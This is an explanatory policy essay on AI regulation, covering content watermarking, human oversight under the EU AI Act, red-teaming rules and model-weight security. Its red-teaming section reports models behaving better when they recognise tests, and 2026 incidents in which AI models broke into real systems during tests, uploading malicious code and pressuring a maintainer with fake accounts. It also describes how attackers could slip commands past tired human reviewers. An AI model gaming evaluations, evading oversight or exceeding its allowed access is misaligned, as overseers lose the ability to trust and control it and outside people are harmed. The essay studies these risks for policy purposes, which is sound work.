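Tracing content to its source requires more information than labelling it. The Code encourages companies to record the names of the AI system and its provider, and the time of creation, in the metadata. This may lead an investigator to the company but not to the person who typed the request. The company would need its own account records to identify that person, and the Code creates no general duty to keep prompts. Errors also matter more in tracing than in labelling, since a false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent person.

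### The gap left by open-weight models

A company that runs its own image generator can add a watermark to every picture before the user receives it, but people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave the watermark out.

The December draft, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), tried to solve this by requiring developers to build marks into the weights during training. But its glossary described the security of such marks as "inherently limited", because the information needed to produce them has to be distributed with the model. The experts later dropped the requirement. The final Code only encourages developers to mark output at the level of the model, and developers that use open-source licences can simply advise users against removing metadata.

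A business that builds a public service on an open-weight model still has to mark the service's output. Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) suggested that such businesses might write watermarking into their contracts with model developers, even though the Code doesn't require it. Those contracts don't cover a person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

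From January 2027, California's AB 853 bars websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generative systems that don't add the required disclosures. The rule could make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't remove existing copies or stop people from altering new ones. It may therefore do more to improve labelling by ordinary users than to hinder people determined to deceive.

### How well does marking work?

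Outsiders know little about how well current watermarks work. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that companies will test their own methods at first, because nobody has yet agreed on common benchmarks. The Code lists what the tests should cover, including compression, cropping, translation and filming a screen, but sets no maximum error rate. Even with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a platform that checked a billion genuine images would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

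Wide use of a watermark isn't evidence that it is reliable. Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies working with Google on transparency tools. A shared watermark would make detection simpler for users, but a successful attack on it would affect more content.

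Image watermarks have done badly in published tests against attackers who adapt. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner tested one general attack on seven watermarking schemes. Without access to the detectors, the attack cut the detection rate for the most resistant scheme to 43%. The winning entry in a watermark-removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference removed 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage to the images (Shamshad and colleagues, 2025). Both teams worked mostly on schemes from academic research, so their results don't give a failure rate for the marks that companies use today. They do show that a watermark's ability to survive compression and cropping is poor evidence that it can survive an expert attack.

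Text watermarks have a similar weakness. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* that edits that kept the meaning could make SynthID-Text much harder to detect. Their modified version improved a combined measure of missed watermarks and false alarms by 11.1% on average, so better designs can help.

That improvement may have a limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that no watermark can resist every attacker with realistic computing power if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version is as good as the original, and to make small changes that often preserve quality and can, over many repetitions, reach a wide range of other good versions. The result holds even if the detector's key stays secret. It doesn't imply that removal is always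 easy or that ordinary users will bother, and the assumptions are less plausible for work whose quality is hard to judge. Still, it is a strong reason to doubt any law that treats permanent marking as achievable, so the qualification about technical feasibility in the European and Californian rules is important.

In practice, the weakest point may be the platform where people see the content. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video containing the provider's provenance metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to find it. The EU Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, whereas China requires them to check it and California will do so from 2027.

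*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the law applied and found adequate watermarking in only a minority. A legal requirement can probably increase that share, because a regulator can generate an image and check it for a mark. This makes a mandate a good way to label content from people who aren't trying to deceive.

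The number of marked images is only a proxy for the number of people who avoid deception. The Code's test of effectiveness is whether people can use a detector and understand its result, and it sets no numerical target for this. A hidden mark helps only if a person or program checks for it. A platform can check images automatically, but a father who gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice is unlikely to run it through a detector before sending money.

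## Requirements for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose staff or decide on loans, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. For decades, researchers have studied how people supervise machines, so there is plenty of evidence about whether such oversight can work.

### What Article 14 requires

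Under the consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
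- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The stop button halts one system in use, which is a smaller task than the emergency shutdown of a whole model.

In a hiring tool, these abilities might mean a screen that shows the application beside the AI's score, and a button that lets the recruiter change the score without asking a manager. The article doesn't specify either feature. It also sets no measure of "effectively", so a provider could read it as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, or as requiring only a button and a warning.

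The Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match would do the most damage. Under recital 73 of the Act, both people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

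A second person's check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each alone would wrongly confirm 10 out of 20 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, about five false matches will get past both, but all ten will if both people misjudge the same blurred photographs.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the supporting technical standards were late and the EU postponed the rules in the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

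### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine. People with this bias may accept a machine's wrong suggestions or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5% of the time.

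The AI in that experiment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real clinic. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, using a commercial AI product. They read 60 cases unaided, then the same cases with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on the 14 healthy cases that the AI flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so these results don't show how AI affects screening overall.

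Overseers also have trouble noticing discrimination, one of the harms Article 14 is meant to prevent. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this work that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

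### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

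The average combines tasks with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

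This finding is awkward for a law that requires human oversight, because AI systems keep improving while the people who supervise them mostly don't. But the experiments measured average performance, such as accuracy, and an overseer who makes little difference to the average might still prevent a rare disaster.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but coding agents provide some of the best recent evidence on oversight, because many of them ask a person for approval before they run a command. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these requests with an automated check as the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. Users had been approving 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

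Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the automated check alone.

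Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and testers who aren't working on their own projects have less reason to be careful. The company also does not report how often its automated check blocked safe commands in the experiment.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who could set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they usually said yes. People in every group reported feeling in control.

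Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on overseers being aware of their own automation bias, but people can feel confident in work whose defects they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't catch. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

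Knowing about the dangers may not be enough to make people oversee AI carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, though perhaps only because heavy users hear about more incidents.

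### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm has made a mistake. The evidence suggested that people can't, and he doubted that training would fix this. He also argued that oversight policies can do harm, because a government can justify using a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency and the software company can then blame that person for any mistakes that get through.

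Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags possible fraud, and one official must review 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour day. She has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she wrongly stops a family's benefits, the office can point out that a human made the decision, even though it chose the software and set her workload.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Article 14 addresses part of his criticism because it puts duties on the company that designs the system, so the company can't leave oversight entirely to the operator. But it doesn't require the evidence he wanted, that real overseers catch a given share of errors.

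### What could make overseers better

Green's critics can reply that most of this evidence is about people who had poor tools, little time or no feedback. Improving these conditions seems to help, although the evidence is stronger for some changes than others.

Feedback is one of the more promising ways to improve oversight. Halfway through the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers saw how well their first three solutions had done. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The benefit of a warning can also fade quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

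Skill in the task matters more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers, false AI alarms swayed the inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones. These results support training overseers to do the underlying job well, which takes much longer than a course on automation bias.

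The interface can help too, but explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Explanations of the AI's fairness did better in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), where people made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and fairness information. Designers can also change what the AI flags. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the British screening study want vendors to set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But extra alarms take time. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

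The effect of time is harder to judge. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched an agent.

Overseers also need the authority to override the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in the EU's own institutions, advises that they be able to act "without fear of repercussions", in the words of a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). None of the experiments described here tested this advice, but it is sensible, because a recruiter who has to explain every override to her manager will soon override less.

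### A reviewer who adds errors

A reviewer who catches many mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches eight of these but also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29.

| | AI alone | With this reviewer | With a reviewer who overturns 0.5% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 20 | 12 | 12 |
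| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Total errors | 20 | 41 | 17 |

The total number of errors doubles because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones, which gives the reviewer more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. A reviewer who corrects eight errors reduces the total only if she wrongly overturns fewer than eight of the 980 correct decisions, or about 0.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to Yan's experiment, in which people asked to approve each action also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. Review still helped, because seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds. If only 20 in 1,000 had been out of bounds, reviewers refusing at the same rates would have stopped 12 bad actions and about 58 good ones.

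Some errors matter more than others. If the eight mistakes would each have denied a patient urgent treatment, and the 29 new ones only delay routine appointments, the reviewer is well worth having. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including the risks that human intervention adds.

To find out whether a real reviewer helps, an organisation needs to test her on cases with known answers, including some with planted errors. It should measure how many wrong decisions she catches, how many correct ones she overturns, and how serious each kind of mistake is. It should test her late in a shift as well as at the start, and compare the results with those of the AI alone and the reviewer alone on the same cases. It also needs to know how common errors are in everyday work. Her approval rate would reveal very little,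 because it doesn't show whether she overturned the right decisions. In the example, 29 of the 37 decisions the reviewer overturns were correct.

Some decisions have no agreed right answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer in hiring may have to apply EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, instead of the provider's statistical measure of fairness. That makes it hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular decision.

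### When agents act faster than people can review

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. Reviewing an hour's work would take 100 minutes. If software passed only the riskiest 5% of actions to the person, the review would take five minutes, but safety would then depend mostly on which actions the software selected.

Article 14 probably allows this kind of arrangement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the article requires that people be able to supervise a running system and intervene, but not that they take part in every decision. Claude Code now works roughly this way. Its automated check blocks risky actions, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

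People might also oversee agents better by making fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers in them, since they may reject a plan only because they wanted something else. A plan also can't cover everything an agent will do, and a person may notice a bad action only after it has happened. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the responses about what would justify more autonomy were requests for agents with firm limits, visible activity or reversible actions. An hour's delay before an agent permanently deletes a file would give a slow reviewer time to object.

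### How well does human oversight work?

The agent studies used systems from 2026, while the experiments in the meta-analysis are at least three years old. People add most when they are better than the AI, so the older results may overstate the value of human oversight in tasks where AI has since overtaken people.

None of these experiments tested reviewers against an attacker who changed tactics to get past them. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so an attacker who had hijacked an agent could wait until its user was tired. The attacker could also disguise a dangerous command, whereas the commands in the experiment were plainly dangerous.

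*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI outside controlled experiments. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

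The presence of an overseer is also only a proxy for preventing harm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a hiring tool has a stop button and that its users have read a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment would show whether these safeguards lead users to turn away fewer good candidates.

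## Requirements to red-team models

Red-teaming means testing an AI model for faults so that the developer can fix them before they hurt anyone. EU law already requires red-teaming for the most capable models.

### What the law asks for

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Under *Recital 114*, providers should test models particularly before first putting them on the market, and may use their own staff or independent outside testers.

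The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists red-teaming as only one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. But a company that relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable must check that those safeguards withstand deliberate attack, and it can hardly do that without red-teaming.

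American proposals are vaguer. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require red-teaming, and defines it only to exclude such tests from its list of incidents. California's recommendations of November 2026 call for independent safety testing, but the Governor's summary doesn't mention red-teaming, so a fixed set of test questions might satisfy them.

The federal bill's definition closely follows President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order mentioned red-teaming eight times and told agencies to write guidelines for it. It described red-teaming as structured testing, "often in a controlled environment", to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs. The U.S. House draft drops the word "discriminatory" and requires that the test take place in a controlled environment and simulate real-world conditions.

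### What a bare requirement leaves open

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether the executive order's definition of red-teaming was precise enough to base rules on. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, five run by AI companies and one held at the hacking conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on how to do red-teaming or how to judge whether it had succeeded.

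The testers were experts, paid members of the public or other language models. Members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm easiest to produce. Two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues noticed a conflict of interest like that of paid auditors. A company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block it.

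Most testers used the model through an ordinary programming interface, which let them check whether its safeguards held. Some experts also received a version without safeguards, so they could test how much damage the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

The choice of harms matters just as much. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. A company could spend months testing for insults, never test whether its model can attack computer networks, and truthfully report that it had red-teamed the model.

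All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues considered red-teaming useful but thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

### What has been standardised since

The EU Code answers many of the questions that Feffer and colleagues raised. California's summary answers fewer.

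| Question | Article 55 | EU Code of Practice | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Not specified | A qualified team, plus independent outsiders in most cases | Independent testers |
| With what access? | Not specified | Adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not specified in the summary |
| For which harms? | Systemic risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the company identifies | Not specified in the summary |
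| For how long? | Not specified | At least 20 business days suits most tests | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| What follows a failure? | The provider must reduce the risk | No release until the risk is acceptable | Not specified in the summary |

The Code leaves companies some discretion. The 20 days are an example of a suitable period, not a minimum. A company does not need outside testers if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already judged safe, or if it has searched for qualified testers and found none. Each company also writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, though it must justify them and include a safety margin in case tests miss something.

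The Code therefore standardises the conditions for testing more than the tests themselves. Article 55's requirement for "standardised protocols" began to apply in August 2025, before the industry had agreed on them. That month, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, reported that evaluations of the most advanced models still lacked technical standards and that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

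There has been some progress since then. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used the Code as a standard for comparing outside testing at eight American and Chinese developers. But *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 on California's AI law, still concluded that the state needed a stronger system for evaluating models.

Detailed standards would make results easier to compare, but they could lock developers into tests that no longer suit newer models. The Code reduces this danger by requiring methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" instead of listing particular attacks. The requirement can then change as methods improve, provided regulators know enough to recognise an outdated test.

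### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 independent requests and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

The result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million requests without a failure. Neither result is very reassuring for a harm that must not happen even once, such as help with building a working biological weapon.

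The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. If the testers had only 30 ideas and reworded each one 100 times, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, they would effectively have run 30 trials, and the upper bound would be about 10%. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound evaluation but gives no number.

Finally, the bound applies only if people use the model the way the testers did. Attackers look for unusual requests that work, and they can keep trying. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

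Red teams also try to make models fail, so their results don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Ten failures in 3,000 hostile requests could come from a model that almost never fails with ordinary customers. Red-teaming can prove that a flaw exists, but it is much worse at showing that none remain.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and the human comparison group scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish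 tests from real use.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. A new training method reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But in further experiments, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

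Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it detects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it detects 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.28%. If the next version detects every test, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, even though the model is just as dangerous in real use.

The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and developers must use up-to-date methods to minimise this risk. They must also give the model tools like those it will have in real use, which should make tests harder to recognise, though a model may still detect a test even when developers meet both requirements.

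### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the attacker was an AI agent that combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections around future training and tests.

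Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

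Government testers had a similar problem. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute said no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could therefore reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

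These incidents are a strong reason to include containment rules in any law that requires tests of dangerous abilities. Without such rules, the law would create more opportunities for a model to escape. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't contain it. Testers need controls that the model can't change, and they should confirm before each test that it can't reach outside systems. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it and warn the owners of any outside system the model enters.

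Containment makes realistic testing harder. An agent that normally works on the internet may behave differently without it, and may infer from the missing connection that it is being tested. Testers can build copies of websites and company networks, but good copies cost money. A law could allow a live connection where a copy isn't realistic enough, with stricter monitoring and limits on what the model can reach.

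Current texts say little about any of this. The Code's appendix on evaluations tells companies to protect their own models and confidential information during tests, but has no specific rule for protecting outsiders from the model. Elsewhere, the Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. That duty covers the model's whole life cycle, so it should apply to an escape during testing.

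### What red-teaming has found

Red-teaming still finds faults that other methods miss, as it did in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

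Outside testing can also have large consequences for a company. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in 2026. After the government learned of their report, the Department of Commerce restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later in June.

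This case shows why developers might not welcome independent evaluators, but the Code gives evaluators some protection. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Requiring independent testing may therefore reveal more faults than requiring developers to test their own models.

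### From finding flaws to reducing harm

Red-teaming has an advantage over the other techniques because testers can examine the exact model that a company is about to release. However, the results go out of date quickly. If the company later gives the model new tools, it may create dangers that the original testers could not have found.

A good red team adapts when an attack fails, so it simulates determined attackers better than a fixed list of questions does. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. But a team that stops after 20 days can't match thousands of attackers who keep working after release and share what they learn.

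Real use also differs from a test because customers connect models to their own data, software and staff. The developer's red team can't try every combination. Monitoring after release, which the Code also requires, can catch some of what the red team missed.

The number of flaws a team finds is only a proxy for safety, since a high number may just mean that the testers are good. The better measure is how much harm the fixes prevent. A law could require the same team to retest the model after the fixes, using both old and new attacks, because a developer can block a particular request without removing the weakness behind it.

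## Requirements to secure model weights

Fixes made after a red-team exercise protect the public only while the developer controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and nobody can undo the theft. Running a stolen model is far cheaper than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that a thief could produce a thousand tokens for less than half a cent.

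### What the legal texts require

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training began, to have administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarised the standard as protections "reasonably designed" for that purpose. The protections would have had to account for "advanced persistent threats", which the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined as adversaries with the expertise and resources to combine hacking, physical access and deception. The bill did not name specific controls, and according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers could decide for themselves how to achieve adequate security.

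*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called the bill's reference to advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated attackers its biggest flaw. Developers would have struggled to comply if courts had read it as a duty to keep out foreign intelligence services. RAND thought off-the-shelf security couldn't do that for a system connected to the internet. But a standard of reasonable design would probably have protected a developer whose weights were stolen despite serious precautions.

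SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Unreleased weights include those of a model that a company sells as a service but doesn't publish. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, though *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

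The EU's voluntary Code is much more specific. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first sets a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it means to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The Code doesn't name foreign states, so a company could claim that it doesn't expect them to attack, but that would be hard to believe from a company with one of the world's best models.

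The Code then lists controls. Among other things, a company should:

- keep a register of every device that stores weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypt weights only into temporary memory;
- use secure hardware to protect weights while the model is running, where appropriate;
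- authorise only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months;
- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave;
- check the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out;
- test the defences with red teams, outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws.

The Code is not binding and has an equivalence clause, so these controls are not technique mandates. Each control has an objective, and a company may use an alternative that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its report to the EU's AI Office. The clause requires a justification but no benchmark, so companies can adopt better methods quickly, but they may also adopt worse ones. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since August 2026, according to the timetable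 in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code exempts a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Five security levels

The Code suggests RAND's report as guidance companies can use to explain their security. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then proposed five security levels, each including the controls of the levels below it.

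| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person |
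| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware-protected computation |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

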